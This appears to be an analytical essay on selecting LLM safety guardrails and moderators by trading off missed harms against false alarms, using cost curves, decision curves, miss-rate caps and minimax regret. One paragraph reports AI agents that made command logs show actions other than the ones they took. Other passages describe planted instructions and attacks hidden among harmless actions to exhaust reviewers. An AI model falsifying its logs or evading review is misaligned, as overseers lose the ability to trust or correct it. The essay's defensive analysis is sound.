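### When a guardrail buys safety with lost work

A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast the consequences of an agent's action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, posted by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues in November 2026, compares agents that had no forecasts, agents that could consult them, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on them. The researchers tested four models on two sets of tasks, digital office work and simulated household chores. The table shows the office work results, scored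 out of 100.

| Agent's model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, mandatory check | Completion, no forecast | Completion, mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The mandatory check improved safety for every model. The drop in completed work ranged from zero for Gemini to more than eight points for GLM. Optional forecasts had little effect, and two of the four models were slightly less safe with them. On household chores, the mandatory check raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models.

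The check also increased the average computing per office task 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 850,000. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that adds 72 cents to every task. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise cause harm and the guardrail prevents half of those cases, the operator pays about $1,430 in computing for each harmful task prevented, before counting any lost work.

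Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to test whether the safety gains came from foresight. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. A buyer who looked only at safety scores would have preferred the guardrail with inverted forecasts to the one with real forecasts, because its safety score was higher, at 90.1, even though its completion score fell to 13.7.

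### How false alarms turn into misses

The cost formula treats the two errors as separate, but false alarms can lead to misses when a person reviews the alarms. A reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless actions in a row expects the next one to be harmless too. If the gate misses a share M of harmful actions and the reviewer wrongly approves a share h of those it holds, the whole system's miss rate is M + (1 − M)h.

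The best-known measurements of this effect come from visual search, the kind of work airport baggage screeners do. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of agents' actions behaved similarly, the overall miss rate would be 37% with a gate that missed 10% of harmful actions and whose alarms were right 1% of the time. It would be 26% with a gate that missed 20% but whose alarms were right half the time.

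There is less evidence about agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had stopped reviewing actions and turned on automatic approval for all of them, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how often sessions with automatic approval go wrong, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

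People don't necessarily answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do. Compared with the other designs, it showed people fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, yet they approved more of those actions. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran. Habit, fatigue, or prompts that didn't make the problem clear may explain some of these approvals.

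Better prompts can help with the latter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant evidence from the agent's earlier steps. But half the requests in that experiment were malicious, and a reviewer who expects half of all requests to be attacks is probably more alert than one who sees two attacks a year. Measuring h for a particular team requires planting occasional test attacks in its ordinary queue.

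Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue would affect a whole system. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. When the gate sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the gate sent only the most suspicious 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, but the simulation shows that if reviewers do tire, holding more actions for review eventually lets more harm through.

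### Attackers change both rates

Attacks are less evenly spread over time than accidents, which happen at a fairly steady rate. An agent that reads public web pages may meet one planted instruction a month, then hundreds in a week after someone publishes a trick that works. The break-even cost ratio for models A and B is about 1,100 when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and 11 when 1 in 100 is. A deployer with a cost ratio of 100 would therefore prefer B in a quiet month and A during a surge of attacks. Comparing the models at both rates shows whether the choice depends on how many attacks arrive.

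The miss rate is unstable because attackers look for whatever the model misses. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 independent attempts past a gate with a 10% miss rate. Attackers can also target the reviewer, as in another of Turan's simulations, where an attacker buried one malicious action among harmless ones. With a gate that held 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a gate that held 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100.

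An AI agent can itself be an adversary that hides its violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in an economic model that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden. The paper cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which some agents developed ways to make a log of their commands show different actions from the ones they had taken. A miss rate measured before agents adapt to an audit may therefore be too low afterwards, and so may a base rate taken from logs that agents can alter.

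### Four settings compared

The table gives the error that usually costs more each time it occurs, and a circumstance that could reverse the answer.

| Setting | Costlier error | Reason | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) | False alarm | The operator can discard the sandbox, but a stop halts unattended work | The sandbox contains real passwords or can reach the internet |
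| Payments | Miss | Money sent to a thief is hard to recover | Payments are small and declined customers leave |
| Patient triage | Miss | A patient who needs urgent care is left waiting | False alarms fill the queue and delay other urgent patients |
| Public customer service | False alarm | Most people ask ordinary questions, and a refusal leaves them without help | The agent can issue refunds or open customers' records |

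A general risk rating can't replace this kind of analysis. In Anthropic's sample, Claude's risk ratings averaged 4.4 out of 10 for retrieving patients' records and 2.2 for automated cryptocurrency trading. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and a firm whose agent trades with the firm's own money could face a much higher risk than the average across many accounts.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's own 2026 error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, which were a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real "overeager" actions, those that went beyond what the user had authorized. If errors are independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would still interrupt a third of sessions with 100 checked actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is overeager, auto mode does less total harm than allowing every action only when a miss is at least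 five times as bad as a false alarm. In a disposable sandbox, a miss may be less harmful than that, and the operator could reasonably run the agent without these checks. On a live production system, a miss could be thousands of times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the 17% miss rate the main concern. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

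## Choosing when the costs are uncertain or disputed

Deployers can often give only a range for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, because the damage from a miss is hard to predict or because colleagues disagree about it. Suppose a forum where 2% of posts are harmful is choosing between Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini, which nearly tied in Hu's *Safety-Flag*. Its support team thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and its safety team thinks it is 100 times as bad. The break-even ratio is about 41, so the support team would choose gpt-5.4-mini and the safety team would choose Qwen. If their estimates were 50 and 500, both teams would choose Qwen despite their disagreement.

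When the break-even ratio falls inside the range, the deployer needs another way to choose, and the right one depends on what the deployer does know.

| What the deployer can state | Method |
|---|---|
| Ranges for both the base rate and the cost ratio | Cost curve |
| How likely harm must be before stopping a case is worthwhile | Decision curve |
| A miss rate that the model must not exceed | Cap on misses |
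| Only the ends of the range, with a choice due now | Minimax regret |

### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, combine the base rate π and the cost ratio λ into one quantity, which they put on the horizontal axis of a graph:

x = πλ / (πλ + 1 − π)

If a model got every case wrong, x would be the share of the total cost that came from misses. It is near 0 when harm is rare or mild, and near 1 when harm is common or severe. The vertical axis shows the model's expected cost as a fraction of that worst possible total. A model with fixed error rates is then a straight line:

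y = FA + (M − FA)x

Each model's line runs from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. Qwen's line falls from 0.186 to 0.087, while gpt-5.4-mini's rises from 0.097 to 0.194. They cross at x = 0.45, so gpt-5.4-mini costs less to the left of that point and Qwen costs less to the right. The forum is at x = 0.17 under the support team's ratio of 10 and at x = 0.67 under the safety team's ratio of 100.

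The graph is most useful when the base rate is also uncertain. If a surge of abuse raised the share of harmful posts to 10%, the teams' positions on the graph would move to 0.53 and 0.92. Both teams would then prefer Qwen, even if they still disagreed about the costs.

The blanket rules also have lines. The line for allowing everything rises from 0 to 1, and the line for blocking everything falls from 1 to 0. A model is worth running only where its line is below both. Qwen's line drops below the "allow everything" line at x = 0.17, so on the support team's estimate Qwen is hardly better than no moderation. Drummond and Holte found that researchers can easily overlook cases where a blanket rule is better. When they approximately reproduced an earlier comparison of classifiers, a blanket rule would have done better than every classifier at two of the four cost ratios tested.

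A deployer can also show on the graph how uncertain the error rates are. Drummond and Holte resample the test results hundreds of times and redraw the line each time. To compare two models, they keep both verdicts on each case paired when they resample, which preserves the errors the models share. The result shows the values of x at which the models differ by more than chance would produce.

If the deployer can assign rough probabilities to positions on the axis, it can use them to calculate each model's average cost. Drummond and Holte credit this idea to a 1999 paper by Adams and Hand. If every position from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, the average cost is (FA + M)/2, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. Choosing by balanced accuracy therefore gives weight to situations the forum will never face.

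### Decision curves

Doctors often find it hard to say how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. They may find it easier to say how likely cancer must be before they would do a biopsy. Vickers and Elkin built a method on this second question in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The answer is the threshold probability, p, and it implies a cost ratio:

λ = (1 − p) / p

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This reverses Elkan's rule for a single case, which derives the threshold from the costs. A forum could similarly ask its moderators how many innocent posts they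 would hold to catch one harmful one.

The method then calculates each model's net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the total number of cases. Each harmful case caught counts as 1, and each false alarm subtracts 1/λ. Net benefit equals π − R/λ, where R is the expected cost from the earlier formula, so at any given ratio the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table gives points on the forum's curves, in harmful posts caught per 10,000 posts after subtracting 1/λ for each false alarm.

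| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-5.4-mini | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 66 | −780 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 91 | 114 | −290 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 146 | 142 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 164 | 152 | 102 |

Flagging nothing always scores 0. Each model flags the same posts in every row because it answers only yes or no, and the threshold changes only the weight given to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) treats medical tests with a yes-or-no result in the same way. If a model gives probabilities instead, the method also moves the model's cut-off to match the threshold, so inaccurate probabilities lower the model's net benefit.

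In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues advise agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds before looking at the curves, so that no one can pick the range that favours a preferred model. If one model is best across the whole range, people can use it whatever their preferences. If the best model changes within the range, the usual conclusion is that neither model has a proven benefit for everyone, or that each suits only people with certain preferences. A medical study can reasonably end there, but a forum that has to moderate posts tonight still needs to choose a model.

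Vickers and colleagues also think statistical significance should matter little at this point. A commuter choosing between two bus routes home should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference could be due to chance. This is right when the choice can't wait and switching has no drawbacks. If the forum could postpone the decision and label more posts, a confidence interval like those Drummond and Holte draw would help it judge whether the delay is worthwhile.

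### Where the two methods agree and differ

In the 2026 version of *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues proved that, at a given threshold, the same model always scores best on a decision curve and a Brier curve. A Brier curve is a type of cost curve that sets each model's cut-off by the same rule as a decision curve. A deployer who has settled on one cost ratio can therefore use whichever graph colleagues find easier to read.

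The methods can rank two differences in opposite orders of size when the differences occur at separate thresholds. A decision curve fixes the cost of a miss at 1 and varies the cost of a false alarm, while a Brier curve fixes the sum of the two costs. In the table, which measures gaps in misses, gpt-5.4-mini leads by 66 at a ratio of 10, and Qwen leads by 13 at a ratio of 100. But if the forum measures the same gaps in false alarms, gpt-5.4-mini's lead is 658 and Qwen's is 1,268. Someone comparing the rows needs to know which cost is really changing, and sometimes both are. In Millard and colleagues' example of prostate screening, older men have fewer years of life to gain from a diagnosis and a higher risk of complications from the biopsy.

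Millard and colleagues also warn that two models with equal net benefit can lead to very different numbers of people being treated. At the forum's break-even ratio of 41, Qwen would flag nearly twice as many posts as gpt-5.4-mini, which matters if reviewers are scarce.

### Capping the miss rate

People who can't agree on how to weigh misses against false alarms may still agree on a maximum miss rate. The deployer drops every model that exceeds this limit and chooses the remaining model with the fewest false alarms. This method suits a deployer whose contract or regulator sets a limit. Statisticians call it Neyman–Pearson classification, after Neyman and Pearson, who developed a similar approach to hypothesis testing. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that researchers testing hypotheses have by convention capped the rate of one of the two errors at 5%.

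*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap on the miss rate for attacks to choose the prompt for a language model that screens requests. One of its procedures generates candidate prompts and tests each on labelled attacks. It keeps those whose miss rate is below the cap with high confidence, then selects the one that lets through the most benign requests. If no prompt qualifies, it selects none. The chosen prompts stayed within the cap on separate test data, and they let through more benign requests when the researchers loosened the cap.

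The confidence requirement matters because a model can meet the cap in a test and exceed it in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 data sets and chose a cut-off for each that only just met a 5% cap on that data. About half of the resulting classifiers had true error rates above 5%.

A small test can't verify a strict cap. By the calculation behind the rule of three, verifying a 5% cap takes at least 59 harmful cases, even if the model catches them all. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives a similar minimum for a model whose scores separate the two classes. Testing more candidates raises the minimum, because one of them is more likely to pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues account for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates.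 With ten candidates and a 5% cap, a flawless model would need 104 harmful cases instead of 59.

Good models can also fail small tests. With 100 harmful cases and a 10% cap, a model can miss no more than four to pass. A model with a true miss rate of 7% would pass only about one such test in six.

*Safety-Flag*, with about 700 harmful items, shows how much the confidence requirement can change the choice. Three of its nine models missed less than 10% of harmful items, and Qwen had the fewest false alarms among them. But Qwen's measured miss rate of 8.7% is too close to 10% to pass at 95% confidence. Gemma-2-9B passes with a miss rate of 7.5%, but it flags 27% of benign posts, compared with 19% for Qwen. After a correction for testing nine models, none passes. The forum would then have to label more posts, accept a higher cap on misses or do without these models.

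The test cases also have to resemble the violations the model will face in use. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the moderation model Llama Guard 3 on two sets of violations. The model missed 15% of a curated set and 46% of a set of malicious instructions planted in the data that agents read, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10%. A deployer who used the curated set to verify that the model misses at most 20% of violations would have no such assurance for planted instructions.

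Once models meet a cap on the miss rate, further reductions in misses don't affect the choice. Under a 10% cap, a model with a 9% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would beat one with rates of 1% and 5.1%, which few deployers would want. A deployer who can give even a rough ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm can avoid this by comparing expected costs among the models that meet the cap.

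### Minimax regret

The forum may have to choose now, using only the two teams' figures. Regret is how much more the chosen model costs than the best model for the true cost ratio. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. To minimize the maximum regret, the forum finds each model's largest regret across the range of cost ratios and chooses the model for which it is smallest. Costs here are per post, with a false alarm costing 1.

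| Model | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 100 | Regret at 10 | Regret at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.200 | 0.356 | 0.066 | 0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.134 | 0.483 | 0 | 0.127 |

The largest regret is about 0.07 for Qwen and 0.13 for gpt-5.4-mini, so the forum would choose Qwen. It needs to check only the ends of the range because both models' costs rise linearly with the ratio.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) considers minimax regret reasonable when it is hard to assign probabilities to the possibilities. A simpler rule is to minimize the worst possible cost, but that uses only the top of the range. If the safety team had said 60 instead of 100, the forum would still choose Qwen under the worst-cost rule, but minimizing regret would lead it to choose gpt-5.4-mini. The worst-cost rule can also be extremely pessimistic. *Decision Theory for Treatment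 Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that in a broad class of policy problems, a planner who follows the equivalent rule can do no better than to ignore all the data. The difference between the two rules is often modest, though. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) found that with randomly generated costs, minimizing regret lowered the average cost by about 4%.

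With two models, minimax regret means comparing the break-even ratio with the middle of the range. The middle of 10 to 100 is 55, which is above the break-even ratio of 41. The answer depends heavily on the top figure, which is often the least certain. Even rough probabilities could reverse it. If the forum thought the ratio was equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range, such as 10 to 20 or 40 to 80, the average ratio would be 39, and gpt-5.4-mini would have a slightly lower expected cost.

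The answer also depends on which cost is uncertain. In the table, the forum knows the cost of a false alarm but is unsure of the cost of a miss. Suppose instead that a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs between $10 and $100. The ratio still ranges from 10 to 100, but Qwen's largest regret is now $6.58 per post and gpt-5.4-mini's is $1.27, so the forum should choose gpt-5.4-mini. Millard and colleagues identified the same problem of units. A deployer can avoid it by writing both costs in dollars or hours before calculating regret.

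The forum could reduce its largest regret to 0.043, lower than with either model alone, by sending a random 66% of posts to Qwen and the rest to gpt-5.4-mini. Montiel Olea and colleagues likewise find that the best rules for minimizing regret sometimes choose at random. Users might reasonably object to having chance decide which model judges their posts.

### Who bears each error

In the biopsy example, both errors affect the same patient, so the patient's preferences can settle how to weigh one against the other. Vickers and colleagues describe a younger patient with school-age children who would want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, and other patients who would rather avoid one. On a forum, flagging an innocent post harms the person who wrote it, while leaving a harmful post up harms someone else. Neither person can choose for the other, and the operator who does choose may be little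 affected by either error.

Jawad and colleagues say that a miss exposes the underlying system to attack, while a false alarm mainly reduces usability. This fairly summarizes how these errors affect the operator, but when an agent sends a fraudulent email, the victim may be a stranger who never agreed to use the product.

Which model is better can depend on whose costs are counted. In this invented example, the forum loses $2 when it wrongly flags a post and $20 when it leaves a harmful one up.

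| Costs included | False alarm | Miss | Cost ratio | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | $2 | $20 | 10 | gpt-5.4-mini |
| Operator and targets of harmful posts | $2 | $200 | 100 | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Operator, targets and wrongly flagged authors | $8 | $200 | 25 | gpt-5.4-mini |

An operator that counts only its own losses happens to reach the same answer here as one that counts everyone's. The forum can make the trade-off easier to discuss by describing its effect on people as well as its cost in dollars. For every 10,000 posts, choosing Qwen over gpt-5.4-mini means wrongly flagging 872 more posts to catch 21 more harmful ones.

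Which users get the false alarms also matters. Model A mostly raised false alarms on unusual but authorized work, so the people who do that work have a stronger complaint than its average false-alarm rate suggests.

Minimax regret is a poor way to settle this kind of dispute because it rewards exaggeration. If the safety team raised its figure from 100 to 1,000, the middle of the range would rise from 55 to 505. The support team could lower the middle by no more than 5, even if it said that misses cost nothing. Reducing the costs themselves would be better. If the forum restored wrongly flagged posts within minutes, and this cut the cost of a false alarm from $8 to $4, the ratio in the last row would rise to 50. Qwen would then be the cheaper model, and wrongly flagged authors would have less reason to complain.

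### Harms that people refuse to price

Some people object to setting any cost ratio for the worst harms. They believe that no number of wrongly flagged posts is as bad as the abuse of a child, and that measuring both on one scale is a moral mistake that makes the abuse easier to accept.

The usual reply is that every choice of model implies a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is, whether or not anyone states it. A forum that chooses gpt-5.4-mini accepts 21 more misses to avoid 872 false alarms, so it acts as if a miss were less than 41 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues make a related point about medicine, that a 40% risk of cancer can't help anyone decide on a biopsy if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. A cap also implies a ratio, which changes with the base rate. A forum that rejects gpt-5.4-mini for Qwen because of a 10% cap treats a miss as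 worse than 41 false alarms when 2% of posts are harmful, and worse than 830 when 0.1% are.

The reply is arithmetically correct, and it can expose inconsistencies. A company that treats a miss as being as bad as 40 false alarms in one product and 4,000 in another should be able to explain why. But choosing a model shows only that the implied ratio is above or below some figure. It does not show that the ratio is right, that the people who bear the harm would accept it, or that the operator was entitled to set it. The choice may simply reflect a small budget or a lack of time.

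The reply also assumes that the operator will run one of the models. Someone who refuses to put a number on a harm may conclude instead that people should check every case where it could occur, or that the operator should withdraw the feature. Those options have drawbacks too, but the operator may be willing to accept them. The operator can sometimes remove an agent's most harmful actions from the trade-off by withholding the permissions they require. For example, an agent without permission to delete the production database can't delete it, even if its gate misses the attempt.

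## Changing the errors instead of choosing between models

So far the forum has had to choose between Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini exactly as Hu tested them. It might do better to change how strict one of them is. Whether this would help depends on why their errors differ. One model may be better at telling harmful posts from innocent ones, or the two may be about equally good at it but differ in how suspicious a post must be before they stop it.

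### Ability and strictness

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of error rates that a model can have at different thresholds. It plots the share of harmful cases the model stops (1 − M) against its false-alarm rate. Stopping nothing puts a model in the bottom left corner, stopping everything puts it in the top right, and guessing puts it on the diagonal between them. Two models at different points on the same curve differ only in strictness. If one model's curve lies above the other's, that model is better at distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones.

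A tester who has only a model's verdicts knows one point on its curve and needs an assumption to draw the rest. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, supplies one. It assumes that the suspicion scores of harmful cases and of acceptable cases form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful cases centred higher. Two numbers then describe a model:

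d′ = z(1 − M) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(1 − M) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, and a higher d′ means the model is better at telling the cases apart. The measure c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a lower c means a stricter model. If an error rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) avoids this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total.

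| Model | z(1 − M) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.36 | −0.89 | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.86 | −1.30 | 2.16 | +0.22 |

The two models have nearly equal ability (d′) but differ in strictness (c). If we treat their results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from −0.15 to 0.33, so chance could easily explain that difference. The difference in c is 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.57.

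Models A and B from the running example tie in a different way. They have the same accuracy, but d′ is about 2.9 for A and 2.3 for B. If the operator loosened A until its false-alarm rate fell to B's 1.1%, A would miss about 28% of harmful cases, while B misses 50%. A deployer who wants B's low false-alarm rate should try adjusting A before buying B.

These calculations assume that the two bell curves have equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small models answering factual questions. With equal widths, a graph of z(1 − M) against z(FA) is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. Safety judgments may behave differently, but the assumption matters for the forum's pair. If the forum loosened Qwen to match gpt-5.4-mini's false-alarm rate, Qwen would miss 17% of harmful posts with a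 slope of 1 and 14% with a slope of 0.7. Since gpt-5.4-mini misses 19%, the two would no longer look nearly equal at the lower slope. A tester with access to the underlying scores can plot the actual curve instead of assuming equal widths.

Ability also varies with the content. Qwen's d′ is about 1.4 on BeaverTails and 3.1 on ToxiChat, a much larger difference than the one between the two models.

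### Moving the threshold

The cheapest point on an ROC curve is where its slope equals (1 − π)/(πλ), a result that follows from the lines of equal cost that Provost and Fawcett draw on the graph. With bell curves of equal width, the model reaches that point when:

c = ln[(1 − π)/(πλ)] / d′

The next table applies this to Qwen on the forum, where 2% of posts are harmful. It gives the weighted error per post, with a false alarm counting as 1.

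| Cost ratio | Best c | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost | Cheaper model as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 3.3% | 34% | 0.100 | gpt-5.4-mini, 0.134 |
| 100 | −0.32 | 21% | 7% | 0.354 | Qwen2.5-32B, 0.356 |

The safety team, which set the ratio at 100, would gain almost nothing from adjusting Qwen, because Qwen is already close to the best setting for that ratio. The support team, which set it at 10, would cut its weighted error total by half if it made Qwen less strict, compared with a third if it switched from Qwen to gpt-5.4-mini.

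Moving a threshold requires a score. Hu used the probability that each model assigned to the "flag" option. OpenAI's interface does not return this probability for gpt-5.4-mini, so the only score available is the confidence from 1 to 10 that the model states in its answer, which allows only a few thresholds. In the six open models that Hu compared, stated confidence was also worse than token probabilities at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

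Once it has the scores, a deployer can sort its labelled cases by score, calculate the cost at each possible threshold and pick the one with the lowest cost. It should then measure the error rates on new cases, because a threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than it will in use.

A deployer can instead treat the score as a probability and stop any case above 1/(1 + λ), following Elkan's rule. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and all six open models Hu tested were overconfident. Hu corrected their probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of "flag" by a constant fitted to labelled items. The constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because it leaves every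 probability on the same side of 50%.

The correction does matter when the cut-off is not 50%. Qwen's constant is 5.9, so a raw probability of 1% becomes about 31%. With a cut-off of 10%, the correction would change the moderator's decision from allowing the post to stopping it. The 31% assumes that half of all posts are harmful, as in Hu's test. On the forum, where 2% of posts are harmful, it falls to about 1%, so the forum has to correct for that rate as well.

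A deployer can change a model's error profile by moving the cut-off, without switching models. Hu concludes that calibration doesn't change the profile and that the choice of model determines it, which is true of calibration with a fixed 50% cut-off.

Sampling temperature, a different setting despite the similar name, controls how random a model's answers are. It is a poor way to adjust strictness because, as Cacioli found, raising it changed the measures of both ability and strictness. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

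### Changing the instructions

When a model exposes no scores, the deployer can often still edit its prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. Some prompts, for example, told the model to refuse requests that might enable harm, and others told it to answer directly when possible. All 13 were stricter under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Ability changed less, rising in some models and falling in others. More detailed instructions also made models stricter but did not reliably raise d′.

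For a model with a d′ of 2.4, switching from an "answer" prompt to a "refuse" prompt would raise the false-alarm rate from about 4% to 7% and lower the miss rate from 26% to 18%. This shift is a little over half the difference in strictness between Qwen and gpt-5.4-mini. There is less evidence for the newest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, only 28 to 30 requests each. They did not test agents.

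Rewording the prompt can sometimes improve a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, especially if the model is weak. When Hu paraphrased the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 1%. It is hard to predict whether a new prompt will do the same, so each one needs its own test.

### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

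A user could state in the prompt how much worse one error is than the other and let the model decide how strict to be. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that review code. The study used 360 software issues, each with one patch that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. In the main comparison, each model estimated the probability that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. In one prompt, both errors were equally bad. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the prompt included the resulting cut-off, a 9.1% probability of failure.

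The costs should affect the cut-off but not the probability, since the patch is the same. But the reported probabilities changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, partly because of ordinary variation between runs. In a smaller test with repeated prompts, the change exceeded that variation by 2 to 7 points, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the excess could have been chance. Three of the four reviewers also shifted in an unhelpful direction, on average rating patches as less likely to fail when told that bad patches were more costly.

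The table shows the cost per issue at the 10:1 ratio. Rejecting both patches costs 1, because one of them is always good.

| Reviewer | Reviewer told the costs and left to decide | Cut-off applied in code to its equal-cost probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Kudum and colleagues then built a pipeline that separates estimating risk from deciding whether to accept a patch. The reviewer estimates the risk from a prompt that doesn't mention the penalties for errors, a second model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) makes its own estimate, and ordinary code combines the two and applies the cut-off. When both errors carried the same penalty, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer, with a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. When the penalty ratio was 10:1, it rejected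 every patch. The reviewers who knew the penalties had still accepted some patches at that ratio, though rejecting them all would have done less harm.

A pipeline that rejects every patch is useless as a reviewer, but rejecting everything is the right response to scores this weak. Gemini warned about 55% of the failing patches and 35% of the passing ones, a d′ of about 0.5. The result also depends on half the patches being bad. If only 10% were bad, the 9.1% cut-off would correspond to about 47% on the balanced test, close to the 50% cut-off at which the pipeline accepted most patches. Separating the risk estimates from the cost ratio is still worth copying, because a deployer can then change the ratio in one line of code without changing the estimates.

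### Sending unsure cases to a person

A deployer can have a person review some cases instead of letting the model decide them all. Suppose that the reviewer is always right and that a review is as bad as r false alarms. For a case with probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is pλ from allowing it, 1 − p from stopping it and r from reviewing it. Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between r/λ and 1 − r. If λ is 10 and r is 0.2, the deployer should send the reviewer every case with a probability of harm between 2% and 80%.

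Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use a related method for content moderation. They train a small second model to predict how likely the LLM moderator's verdict is to be right, and send cases with a low likelihood to human reviewers. They price reviews by staff time and errors by the customers a company would lose, which makes a review about 64% as costly as an error. Their formula assigns the same cost to misses and false alarms, so a deployer who considers misses much worse would need to set separate costs. The moderator can also flag a case as lacking evidence, which sends it to senior reviewers, or as not covered by the policy, which leads to a change in the guidelines.

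The benefit depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu removed the items each model was least confident about and measured its error rate on the rest.

| Model | No review | Least-confident 20% removed | Least-confident 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
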